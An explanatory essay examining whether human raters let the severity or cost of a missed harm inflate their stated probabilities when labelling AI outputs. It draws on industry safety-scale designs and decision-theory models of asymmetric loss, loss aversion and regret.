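# Do Human Raters Let the Cost of a Miss Inflate Their Judgments of How Likely an AI Output Is to Cause Harm?

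## What a harm label records

A harm label is a person's recorded judgment about a piece of text from an AI system, such as that the text is safe, unsafe, or 70% likely to hurt somebody. The person is called a rater, or in many papers an annotator. A label that states how likely an output is to cause harm is a harm likelihood label. Companies and research groups collect thousands of harm labels to train and test safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

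A harm likelihood label is supposed to record a probability. But a rater may put down a higher number for an output that could end in a death than for one that could end in a rash, even when the chance of harm is the same, because the first feels more dangerous and the rater would hate to have approved it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on people who label AI outputs, so the case for or against it has to rest on inference from other kinds of judgment. That inference only works if it is clear how the labels are used and what people mean by "likely to cause harm". They mean at least three different things by it.

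### From a rater's answer to a classifier

Harm classifiers can be trained on raters' labels with little processing in between. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of difficult chatbot requests by running a rough classifier over an existing collection and keeping the uncertain cases, those with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Raters read each request, wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, and chose one of four labels: Completely Safe, Uncertain Safe, Uncertain Harmful or Completely Harmful. The team then merged these labels into safe and harmful and trained new classifiers on the result. One training method rewarded the classifier for good answers but gave zero reward to any answer that disagreed with the human label.

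These raters labelled users' requests, not AI outputs, but labels for outputs can be used to train a classifier in the same way. During training, the human label counts as the right answer, whatever the rater had in mind when choosing it. Agreement between raters on the merged labels was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The requests were hard by design, so that figure probably understates how well raters agree on ordinary material.

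Labels also serve as the answer key for testing classifiers. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts independently labelled every chatbot response, and the majority verdict became the gold standard. For *TWGuard* (2026), a safety filter for one local linguistic context, annotators discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes a procedure at Microsoft in which two annotators independently labelled 571 of 1,250 prompt-response pairs, and the team settled disagreements with the help of two more reviewers. One of the original annotators then labelled the remaining 679 pairs alone.

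Hu and colleagues also scored language models against these labels. When GPT-5, using a written rubric, judged a response harmful, the human label agreed only 23% of the time. They attribute most of the mismatches to the model, which they say wrongly flagged alarming words and educational passages. They may well be right, but the figure would be the same if the raters had erred, because the test counts every disagreement as the model's mistake. Majority votes and discussion help correct careless errors but not biases that all the raters share, and a tendency to give higher numbers to grave harms would be a shared bias.

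A newer approach depends less on labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reads a developer's written policy at the moment of use, whereas a traditional classifier infers the boundary from many labelled examples. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the model that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so labels and the judgments raters record in them still matter.

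### Two pieces of bad advice

Suppose a chatbot gives two users wrong medical advice, and each piece of advice has a 10% chance of harming the user. The harm would be an upset stomach for the first user and liver failure for the second.

The probability of harm is 0.1 in both cases, but the severity, or how bad the harm would be if it happened, is very different. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. If a stomach upset counts as 1 unit of badness and liver failure as 1,000 (the units are arbitrary), the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the stomach advice and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for the liver advice. Anyone with time to fix only one should fix the liver advice. But a label that records only likelihood is 10% for both.

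A rater or a classifier can miss a harmful output by treating it as safe, or raise a false alarm by treating a safe output as harmful. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, an overview for developers, warns that the company's configurable filters may do either. If ten of a hundred outputs like the liver advice will hurt someone, letting all of them through produces ten misses, and blocking all of them produces ninety false alarms. Nobody can tell in advance which ten are harmful, so the usual approach is to set a threshold, the probability of harm above which a rater flags an output or a system blocks it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

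A threshold on probability cannot separate the two pieces of advice. At 5% it stops both, and at 20% it lets both through. Someone who wants to stop only the liver advice has to either account for severity openly, with a second number or a separate threshold for grave harms, or record a probability higher than 10% for the liver advice.

In principle, a calibration check would show whether raters inflate their estimates of how likely harm is. A rater is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often harm occurs, so about ten of every hundred outputs they rate at 10% should turn out to harm someone. But the check requires knowing the outcomes, and a labelling team will seldom learn what happened to the user who read the advice.

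A number between 0 and 1 can look like a calibrated probability without being one. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the "toxicity" of online comments since 2017, and researchers have used it heavily to label text, filter training data and grade language models. (It shuts down on December 31, 2026.) Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not. Real forums rarely look like that. Suppose one comment in fifty is toxic, and suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right for the half-and-half collection. If toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a forum comment with that score is toxic:

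(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

That is under 5%, so a moderator who took the score of 70% at face value would overestimate the figure by a factor of about fifteen, even if no rater had exaggerated.

### Three meanings of "likelihood of harm"

The calculation above assumed that there is a fact about whether a comment is toxic. For harm in general, the relevant fact depends on which question the rater thinks they are answering.

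Raters are often asked whether an output breaks a policy. Annotators checking the labels in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, received a text, a risk category and the relevant safety rule, and decided whether the text violated the rule. They found this hard for chatbot responses, which had been written to be borderline. Individual annotators matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority of ten matched it 82.7% of the time. So a rater can reasonably say "I am 70% sure this breaks the rule", but that uncertainty is about how the rule applies to the text and would remain even if no user ever read it.

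Likelihood can also mean the chance that another rater would flag the output. People commonly read Perspective's scores this way. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because the score does not correspond to agreement among annotators. Still, the question is sensible, and some researchers now ask it directly. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) prompts a language model to estimate the percentage of a demographic group who would rate a comment toxic or very toxic. In its worked example, the estimate for women is 2% for a cheerful message about women's month. Polling people could check such an estimate, but it would measure their opinions of the comment, not whether the comment did any damage.

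Finally, "likelihood of harm" can mean the chance that someone is hurt. Only this meaning makes the rating a forecast of an event. For the liver advice, that chance depends on whether the user believes the chatbot, acts on what it wrote, has a vulnerable liver, and fails to see a doctor in time. The question has an answer, but it is hard because a rater has little information about any of these things.

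Both pieces of advice have a 10% chance of hurting someone, but the right answer for each depends on which of these meanings applies. If the policy forbids false medical advice, both outputs break it, and the right answer is close to 100% for each. If the policy forbids only advice that could cause serious injury, only the liver advice breaks it. If the question is how likely another rater is to flag the advice, the right answers might be 50% for the stomach advice and 90% for the liver advice.

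A higher number for the liver advice is a mistake only if the question was about how likely people were to get hurt. A rater who took the question to be about policy, or about what colleagues would flag, can correctly give the graver output a higher number. To show that severity inflates stated probability, an experimenter therefore has to make sure that the raters were forecasting an event, which gets harder as the wording gets looser.

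Even careful definitions can combine different meanings. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, which is a forecast. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to annotators changed the "and" to an "or", so a rater could apply the label for rudeness alone or for the expected departure alone. A toxic label might therefore record either an opinion about manners or a prediction about behaviour, and someone training a model on the labels could not tell which. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so the prediction may not be a good one.

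### How scales in use treat probability and severity

The big AI companies label harm in quite different ways. Software assigns most of the scores that follow, but the scales are still relevant because a human rater could be asked to use any of them.

Google's Gemini API, which gives developers access to its Gemini models, rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. According to Google's current *Safety settings* guide, the API blocks content based on that probability, not its severity. Google explains that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a developer might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these extra filters are off unless a developer turns them on.

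The probability score in this example concerns whether a sentence about a robot punching someone belongs in a category of unsafe content. That is much closer to a judgment about policy than to a forecast of injury. The score has the same meaning in Google Cloud, the company's service for business customers. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines it as the likelihood that a response "is associated with the respective harm", so a developer would be wrong to read "high probability" as "someone will probably get hurt".

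Google Cloud's filters, however, score probability and severity separately for each category of harm. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are sorted into the same four levels. In a sample result, a response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content (high) and 0.43 for its severity (medium). Developers can set the filters to block based on probability alone or to block when either score reaches a chosen level. The second method is the current default, though an older reference page, last updated in October 2025, lists the first as the default. Customers who set the filters through the web console can use only the probability scores.

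The default method blocks a response if either its probability score or its severity score is too high, whereas a calculation of expected harm would multiply the two. In the same sample result, the response's hate speech scores are negligible for probability (0.11) and low for severity (0.28). At the strictest setting, that low severity would be enough to block it. A developer may well want such a cautious rule. The design rightly keeps both scores, so anyone who dislikes the way Google combines them can combine them differently.

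OpenAI combined likelihood and severity into a single grade. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training chatbots to give partial, safe answers where earlier models refused. To find out how bad the remaining failures were, the researchers had a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before it answers) grade the harmfulness of each response. The instructions tell the model to identify the category of harm, reason about the likelihood and then the severity, and output one level from 0 to 3. The final answer does not include the separate judgments of likelihood and severity.

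The paper describes the levels roughly as follows:

- Negligible: the worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely.
- Low: the worst case is moderate and harm is unlikely.
- Moderate: the worst case is moderate and the chance of harm is more than trivial.
- High: the worst case is severe, or a moderate or severe harm is likely.

The stomach advice and the liver advice both have a probability of 10%, but their grades are at opposite ends of this scale. The stomach advice is Negligible because its worst case is mild, and the liver advice is High because its worst case is severe. The grade descriptions also overlap, so an output with an extremely small chance of causing a catastrophe fits both Negligible and High. Yuan and colleagues offer the descriptions only as rough ones, and their grader may resolve such cases sensibly, but a human rater with the same list would have to guess.

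Combining severity and likelihood in a single grade also limits what the results can show. On prompts about biological risks, the harmfulness grader rated 42.7% of the unsafe responses from OpenAI's older model o3 as Moderate or High, against 14.7% for GPT-5. Readers can't tell how much of this large improvement came from milder worst cases and how much from a smaller chance of harm, although the paper presents the whole analysis under the heading of severity. OpenAI did keep the policy question separate. Another automated grader used the content policy to decide whether each response was safe or unsafe, and the harmfulness grader was not given the policy.

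Microsoft's Azure scale measures severity and leaves out probability. Microsoft currently sorts content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. Neural classification models assign the grades, and customers choose the severity level at which flagging begins. An older Microsoft page, *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, states that the level is meant to reflect "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". Wrong medical advice falls outside the four categories. If a fifth category covered it, a correct grading would put the liver advice well above the stomach advice, because the scale measures severity.

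Human annotators in the study by Hu and colleagues also graded prompts and responses on Azure's scale, after the team had merged its 0 to 7 range into four levels. Of the 1,250 responses, 1,109 were labeled safe, 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. These labels record human judgments of harm but not of how likely it is, so nobody should read "high" as "probable".

### Blending on instruction and blending unasked

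OpenAI's grader is following instructions when it gives the liver advice a higher grade than the stomach advice. A human rater using the same scale would also be right to consider severity. The scale loses information by combining severity and likelihood in one grade, but it does so openly, and any fix is up to its designers.

The open question concerns a different case, in which the instructions ask only for the chance that someone is hurt. A rater might answer 10% for the stomach advice and 25% for the liver advice, perhaps because a miss would be so much worse than a false alarm in the liver case. This is blending in the strict sense, which means letting severity or the cost of a miss affect an answer that should state probability alone. People who use the label will take the 25% for a forecast.

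Actual labelling work does not always separate likelihood from severity so clearly. OpenAI also had human reviewers rate responses to 2,000 prompts from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), without showing them the company's policy. The reviewers were told to judge strictly "the risk of enabling harm", but in everyday speech "risk" can mean the chance of something bad, how bad it is, or both. The instruction therefore left it unclear whether a reviewer should mark the liver advice down for its severity. The labels that Ferrao and colleagues used are similarly ambiguous. They meant the four steps to capture how certain the rater was, but "Completely Harmful" also sounds like a description of something very bad. A rater who was equally sure about both pieces of advice could easily choose it for the liver advice and "Uncertain Harmful" for the stomach advice.

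A severity effect is a higher stated probability for a worse outcome when the evidence for both outcomes is the same. It is hard to spot in ordinary labelling data because a single rating of 25% doesn't show whether severity raised it. Detecting it requires an instruction that plainly asks how likely people are to get hurt, and at least two outputs that differ in how bad the harm would be but not in anything that affects its likelihood.

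## Unequal costs of error and the probability a rater reports

A rater who gives the liver advice a higher number than the evidence supports may still understand probability well. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, the psychologist Elke Weber (1994) argued that people who must give one number for something uncertain consider the consequences of being wrong. If an estimate that is too low would be worse than one that is too high, they raise their estimate to protect against the worse error. They may do this without noticing.

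This is a case of asymmetric loss, where erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other. Weber was reviewing research on judgment in general, not on AI labelling, but the idea is precise enough to be written as equations that predict when raters should inflate their answers and by how much.

### Skin cancer and a used Volvo

Weber's medical example comes from a 1990 experiment with Hilton that asked people to put a number on the phrase "slight chance". Most of them gave a higher number for a slight chance of gastric disturbances than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because gastric disturbances are more common. But people who thought they were equally prone to both gave skin cancer the higher number. Weber's explanation is that someone who underestimates the chance of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, whereas someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups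 and then feels relieved.

The example looks a lot like the stomach advice and the liver advice, but these people were interpreting someone else's vague words, while a rater has to judge the chance of harm from the output itself.

In the second example, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) told people that they were acting for either the buyer or the seller of a used car, gave them several estimates of the car's value, and asked for its "true" value. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates and the sellers' agents to the high ones.

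Weber illustrates this with a vintage Volvo. A mechanic values it at $2,300 and an uncle who likes fixing cars values it at $1,800. The mechanic knows more, so the estimates get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an average of $2,150. A buyer worries about paying too much and takes off a quarter of the $500 gap between the estimates, ending at $2,025. A seller adds the same amount and ends at $2,275. (The quarter is there only for illustration.)

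In the experiment, both groups had to judge the car's true value, but their roles still affected their answers. If judgments of probability are affected in the same way, a clearly worded question about how likely people are to get hurt may not be enough to stop the cost of a miss from influencing raters' answers.

I will use "shading" to mean moving an estimate away from the costlier error. Weber expects shading only when the person is uncertain about the quantity and the two errors differ in cost. If the other error becomes the costlier one, the shading should change direction.

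A rival explanation is that grave outcomes attract more attention. Weber suggests separating the two explanations by changing the payoffs for each kind of error while keeping the description the same. If attention alone explains the effect, the answers should not change. Weber expected both explanations to be partly right.

### When to flag an output

The simplest case is a yes/no label. Let *p* be the probability that an output causes harm, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the output has an expected cost of *p*M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)F. Flagging is cheaper when *p*M > (1 − *p*)F, which rearranges to:

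*p* > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the rater's threshold, and it depends only on the cost ratio, M/F. The threshold is 50% at a ratio of 1, 20% at 4, 10% at 9 and 1% at 99.

Doctors have had a version of this rule, with "treat" in place of "flag", for almost fifty years. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. Because doctors often find it hard to put numbers on the costs, the paper starts from the probability *p* and works out the cost ratio needed to justify treatment, which must be above (1 − *p*)/*p*. One of its cases is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Treatment would make sense only if failing to treat her were at least about 16 times as costly as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that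 it is, and suggest waiting.

For both pieces of medical advice, *p* is 10%, so the critical ratio is 9. A rater should flag either piece if missing it would be more than nine times as bad as blocking it needlessly. That seems plausible for liver failure but much less so for an upset stomach. The rater can therefore flag the liver advice and pass the other while believing that they are equally likely to hurt someone.

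Correct decisions may have costs too. Elkan (2001) shows in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the costs of all four combinations of decision and truth still reduce to a single threshold, as long as errors cost more than correct decisions. M is then the extra cost of passing a harmful output instead of flagging it, and F is the extra cost of flagging a safe output instead of passing it.

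Uncertainty about *p* shouldn't change whether a rater flags an output either. A rater who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 15% should make the same decision as one who is sure it is 10%, because the expected costs of flagging and not flagging depend only on the average of *p*.

### Why a flag cannot separate belief from cost

Suppose one rater believes that *p* is 0.5 and has a cost ratio of 1, and another believes that *p* is 0.1 and has a cost ratio of 9. Their thresholds are 0.5 and 0.1, so each rater is exactly at their threshold. If F is 1, the first rater expects a cost of 0.5 from either decision, and the second expects a cost of 0.9 from either. A little more evidence of harm would make both flag the output, and nobody could tell from their flags that the first rater thinks harm is five times as likely as the second does.

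More flags from the same raters would not help. The flagging rule can also take this form:

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (M / F) > 1

The first term is the odds of harm. Multiplying the odds for every output by nine and dividing the cost ratio by nine leaves every product, and therefore every flag, unchanged. A rater's whole record therefore fits high estimates of harm with little worry about misses just as well as low estimates with a lot of worry. Loss aversion or anticipated regret could cause that worry, but the flags would be the same whatever its source.

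An answer key helps only partly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring people who check AI-written drafts with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to report them. But in its formula, the best cut-off for reporting an error is the odds that a statement is true multiplied by the ratio of the stakes of a false alarm to those of a miss. Someone who reports few errors may therefore think that errors are rare or that missing them does little harm.

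A labelling team can at least give every rater the same standard. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark about when a clue should change a story character's belief, uses a shared criterion for sufficient evidence. It explains that personal thresholds would have made the reference answers depend on factors such as prior confidence and risk preferences. A shared standard makes flags easier to compare, but it does not show what probability each rater had in mind.

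### How far the reported number moves

If Weber is right, a rater who is unsure of *p* may adjust their estimate to guard against the worse error, even when asked to state *p* directly.

Suppose the rater has a range of plausible values for *p* in mind and reports a single number, *x*. If *p* is really higher than *x*, the rater has understated the danger, at a cost of M for each unit of error. If *p* is lower, the cost is F for each unit. (M and F were the costs of wrong decisions before. Here they are the costs per unit of error in the report.)

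Let G(*x*) be the probability, in the rater's own opinion, that *p* is no higher than *x*. Raising the report slightly adds a cost of F per unit if *x* was already too high, which has probability G(*x*). It saves M per unit if *x* was too low, which has probability 1 − G(*x*). The rater does best to keep raising the report until the two balance, at F × G(*x*) = M × (1 − G(*x*)), or:

G(*x*) = M / (M + F)

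The value of *x* that satisfies this is a quantile of the rater's belief. It is the median when the cost ratio is 1 and the 90th percentile when the ratio is 9, meaning the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the true *p* is no higher than *x*. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, shows that quantiles are also the best reports under a broader family of cost functions.

Suppose a rater's belief about *p* follows a Beta(2,18) distribution. Beta distributions describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, and this one has a mean of 2/20, or 0.10. Someone might hold roughly this belief after seeing 20 similar outputs, two of which caused harm. For this belief, G(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁸(1 + 18*x*). At cost ratios of 1, 4 and 9, the best reports are the 50th, 80th and 90th percentiles, which are about 0.087, 0.150 and 0.190.

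Suppose a rater holds identical beliefs about the stomach advice and the liver advice, but the cost ratio is 1 for the stomach advice and 9 for the liver advice. The rater then reports about 9% for the stomach advice and 19% for the liver advice, a severity effect of ten percentage points. If the beliefs are sound, the liver label is nearly double the true rate, and the stomach label is slightly too low because the distribution's long upper tail pulls its mean above its median.

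The formula predicts that a rater who is sure of *p* will not shade the report, since every quantile of that belief is the same number. Shading should grow with uncertainty. A Beta(20,180) belief has the same mean as Beta(2,18), 0.10, but reflects about 200 cases, and at a cost ratio of 9 it gives a report of only 0.128. Labels for unfamiliar harms should therefore be the most inflated, because raters have little evidence about them. If false alarms instead cost nine times as much as misses, the rater with the Beta(2,18) belief should report the 10th percentile, about 0.028. A rater whose employer complains mainly about overblocking might therefore understate the chance of harm.

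Shaded labels can also make a system count severity twice. Suppose a rater has a Beta(1,19) belief, with a mean of 0.05, and a cost ratio of 9. The rater's best report is 0.114. If the system's designer has already lowered the threshold to 0.10 because the harm is severe, the system blocks the output, even though the rater's mean belief is half the threshold. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn of a related error in medicine. The standard rule assumes that the probability of a disease is independent of the value of the outcomes, so doctors can count an outcome twice if it is also part of the disease's definition, as with a recurrent blood clot.

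### Whether raters treat the number as an action

All of this assumes that raters consider the consequences of the number they choose. That is easy to believe when they are flagging an output to block it, but less so when their number goes into a dataset and has no effect they can see.

Weber's own review contains evidence against the assumption. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1992) found that people gave unbiased estimates when asked directly for the probabilities of uncertain events, and Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten also obtained very accurate estimates in several domains. Weber suggests that concern about costs may sometimes affect people's choices but not their direct probability judgments. If that holds for raters, costs would still affect which outputs they flag but not their harm likelihood labels, which would be a good reason to ask for numerical estimates. However, Bar-Hillel and Budescu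 were looking for wishful thinking, which is different from caution about grave harm.

On the other side, Weber points to a large body of research on perception in which people adjusted to the costs of errors with little effort and without necessarily being aware of it. A rater might therefore adjust a reported probability without deciding to. But this research developed around detection tasks, which are more like flagging an output than stating a probability.

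In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that forecasters without explicit guidance may report means, medians, modes or, under asymmetric loss, other quantiles. Gneiting wants forecasters to know in advance either how they will be scored or which of these to report. If a guide contains only the question "How likely is harm?", raters know neither, so one may report a mean and another something like a 90th percentile.

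Raters who do think about consequences may also depart from the formula. If a system blocks only outputs with labels above 20%, a rater who wants the liver advice blocked has a reason to report more than 20%, even when certain that *p* is 10%.

### What changes if the costs are not linear

Linear costs make the algebra easy, but raters may not have them. A large error may be far worse than several small ones. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, describes the case where the cost grows with the square of the error. The best report is then an expectile, which is to the mean roughly what a quantile is to the median. For the Beta(2,18) belief, cost ratios of 1, 4 and 9 give reports of about 0.100, 0.139 and 0.165. Unequal costs still shade the report upward, but at ratios of 4 and 9 the reports are lower than under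 linear costs.

*The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis* (Norstrøm, 1996) proposes a loss function for engineers who estimate the risk of disasters. The loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, which rules out an estimate of zero. In the function's simplest form, the best estimate is the square root of the sum of the squared mean and the variance. This formula raised the estimated failure rate of an offshore pump by 33%. It gives 0.120 for the Beta(2,18) belief and 0.102 for the better-informed Beta(20,180) belief, so here too the shading shrinks as the rater learns more. Other loss functions can be harder to work with, and *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1994) uses numerical methods for the more complicated ones.

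A bigger change comes from asking what the rater is trying to be close to. The calculations so far measure the error against *p*, which nobody ever observes. A rater may instead imagine the outcome, counting 1 if someone gets hurt and 0 if not, and dread having given a low number to something that then hurt somebody. Suppose the cost is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, multiplied by M if harm occurs and by F if it does not. A general result of Gneiting's on weighted scoring then gives this as the best report:

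*p*M / (*p*M + (1 − *p*)F)

When *p* is 0.10 and the cost ratio is 9, a rater reports 0.50. A rater who is completely sure of *p* would report the same number, which contradicts the prediction that raters don't shade their reports when they are certain.

| Cost ratio | Linear cost, error measured against *p* | Squared cost, error measured against *p* | Squared cost, error measured against the outcome |
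|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.308 |
| 9 | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.500 |

All three columns rise with the cost ratio, so the effect has the same direction whether or not costs are linear. Its size clearly depends on the form of the costs, so 0.190 is not a forecast of what real raters will write.

Existing labels are unlikely to show which column is closest to the truth. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) argues that even forecasts and outcomes cannot identify a forecaster's loss function, because many different loss functions lead to the same best report. Under some assumptions, these data can identify which quantile or expectile the forecaster seems to be reporting. *Estimating Loss Functions of Experts* (2011) uses a simple regression to estimate how asymmetric an expert's loss function is,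 and applies it to sales forecasts, but the method assumes normal distributions. Both approaches require data on outcomes, which labelling teams seldom have.

### Whether raters have a range of beliefs about *p*

The quantile formula also applies only to a rater who has a range of values in mind. A rater who thinks only "about 10%" has no higher quantile to report, so any shading would have to come from choosing a number to land on the desired side of a threshold or from imagining the outcome.

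Other raters may have no settled belief. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators whose harm ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning. One of them gave 100 to a request about tampering with boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical terms. The paper interprets this as annotators forming their criteria on the spot, based on whichever words stand out. The annotators rated how harmful the prompts were, not how likely harm was, but people who rate this erratically probably don't have a well-defined distribution over *p*.

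Weber's account can still hold, because the mental process it describes is much less precise than the formula. A person starts from a first guess and imagines other possible values. If the prospect of underestimating frightens them, they imagine more values above the guess than below it, and their answer moves upwards. This predicts the direction of the shading but not its size.

Erratic ratings would also make shading hard to see. The ten-point severity effect in the linear example is small next to swings of more than 30 points in a single person's ratings. Averaging over enough raters and outputs should cancel most of the random swings, but it would not remove shading in a shared direction.

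## Loss aversion, regret and fear of blame

A rater could have a cost ratio of 9 for the liver advice for several reasons. Liver failure is terrible for the user, and a rater who cares about users will weigh it heavily. The rater may also mind causing a loss more than withholding a benefit, dread learning that an output they approved hurt someone, or worry about failing a quality audit. The algebra above combines all of these into one number, M, but a labelling team can't treat them all alike, because it can change its audit rules but not how serious liver failure is.

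The threshold should take account of the harm because users bear it. Loss aversion, anticipated regret and fear of blame concern what is at stake for the rater, not for users, so they should affect neither the label nor the threshold.

### The size of loss aversion

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often the status quo. In a simple version, a gain of *x* has the value *u*(*x*) and a loss of the same size has the value −λ*u*(*x*), where λ (lambda) is the loss aversion coefficient. Someone with a λ of 2 weighs a loss twice as heavily as a gain of the same size.

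Researchers often measure λ with bets. Suppose someone accepts a coin toss that wins €6 or loses €3, but refuses if the possible loss is €4. If value is proportional to money, λ is between 1.5 (6/4) and 2 (6/3).

The most thorough estimate comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. It found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102. That is a little below the famous figure of 2.25, which came from 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical lotteries, according to an earlier version of the paper (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021). The earlier version also describes a much narrower meta-analysis by Walasek and colleagues, who refitted a single model to the raw data behind 19 estimates and got an average of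 1.31.

Researchers also disagree about how general loss aversion is. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* describes experiments in which Ert and Erev made losses weigh more or less by changing the stakes or which option preserved the status quo. Gal, another critic, suspects that people refuse to trade away a mug out of inertia rather than strong feelings about losing it. Mrkva and colleagues argued in 2020 that loss aversion varies with circumstances but is real. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zeif and Yechiam reproduced the 2020 findings with the original method. But in five further studies with 2,001 participants, in which gains and losses were symmetrical and came in random order, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

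That last result matters for raters because they usually have little at stake in a single label, perhaps a few cents or one mark on a quality score. The user's stake may be huge, but for loss aversion to apply, the rater would have to feel the user's loss as their own.

### What the coefficient does to a label

Loss aversion raises the cost ratio only if the rater treats a miss as a loss, because the user is injured, and a false alarm as a forgone gain, because the user doesn't get a helpful answer. The ratio then becomes λM/F. If the rater treats both errors as losses, λ multiplies both M and F and cancels out. For the same reason, as Brown and colleagues point out, researchers cannot measure λ with bets that offer only losses. A rater who loses a mark for either kind of error is facing a bet like that.

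Suppose the rater does see a miss as a loss and a false alarm as a missed gain. As before, the rater has a Beta(2,18) belief about both pieces of advice, and the cost ratios without loss aversion are 1 for the stomach advice and 9 for the liver advice. Under linear costs, a λ of 1.955 has these effects:

| Advice | λ | Cost ratio | Threshold for flagging | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
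| Stomach | 1 | 1 | 50% | 8.7% |
| Stomach | 1.955 | 1.96 | 34% | 11.5% |
| Liver | 1 | 9 | 10% | 19.0% |
| Liver | 1.955 | 17.6 | 5.4% | 22.3% |

Loss aversion raises both reports by about three percentage points, so the gap between them, which is the severity effect, grows only from 10.3 points to 10.7. Nearly all of that gap exists without loss aversion, because liver failure is worse for the user.

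The result is less stark if the rater measures errors against the outcome and the penalty is the square of the error. The gap then grows from 40 points to 48, but most of it still comes from the harm to the user. In both versions, a loss-averse rater inflates all labels, so looking only at the gap between grave and mild harms would miss much of the inflation.

### Regret and the chagrin factor

Someone can regret a decision without being loss averse. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), Bell described regret as the sense of loss people feel on learning that another option would have been better. Some people will give up money to avoid that feeling. Loomes and Sugden developed a similar theory at about the same time. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* summarises the shared idea that people get utility from what they chose, and also suffer regret or enjoy "rejoicing"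 when they compare it with the option they gave up. Prospect theory instead compares outcomes with a reference point.

In *The 'chagrin factor' and qualitative decision analysis* (1985), the physician Alvan Feinstein gave the name "chagrin factor" to doctors' tendency to avoid whichever choice would cause them the most chagrin if it turned out badly. For example, a doctor might order a test that is very unlikely to find anything because missing a cancer would be so hard to live with.

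Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, built regret into the treatment threshold. Their model gives some weight, *g*, to an intuitive system that feels regret and treats every possible outcome as equally likely, and the rest to a deliberate system that uses the actual probabilities. Let T be the ordinary threshold and *r* the regret over a miss divided by the regret over a false alarm. If the regret over a false alarm is equal to its ordinary cost, the new threshold is:

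T × [1 − *g*(*r* − 1) / (2(1 − *g*))]

Setting *r* equal to the cost ratio for each piece of advice and *g* to 10% lowers the threshold for the liver advice from 10% to 5.6%. The rater behaves as if the cost ratio had risen from 9 to 17. The threshold for the stomach advice stays at 50% because the two regrets are equal and cancel out. Regret can therefore widen the gap between the thresholds for grave and mild harms, where loss aversion would mostly move both thresholds.

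In this model, the doctor's threshold changes but the estimated probability of disease does not. Most of the evidence on regret is also about actions. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a study by Hemmerich and colleagues of doctors who had lost a patient while waiting to see whether a small aneurysm needed surgery. These doctors operated sooner on the next patient, even where guidelines advised against it. Regret is one explanation, but the doctors may also have come to see such aneurysms as more dangerous. In another study, included in the systematic review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, general practitioners who expressed regret were more likely to order a blood test for prostate cancer.

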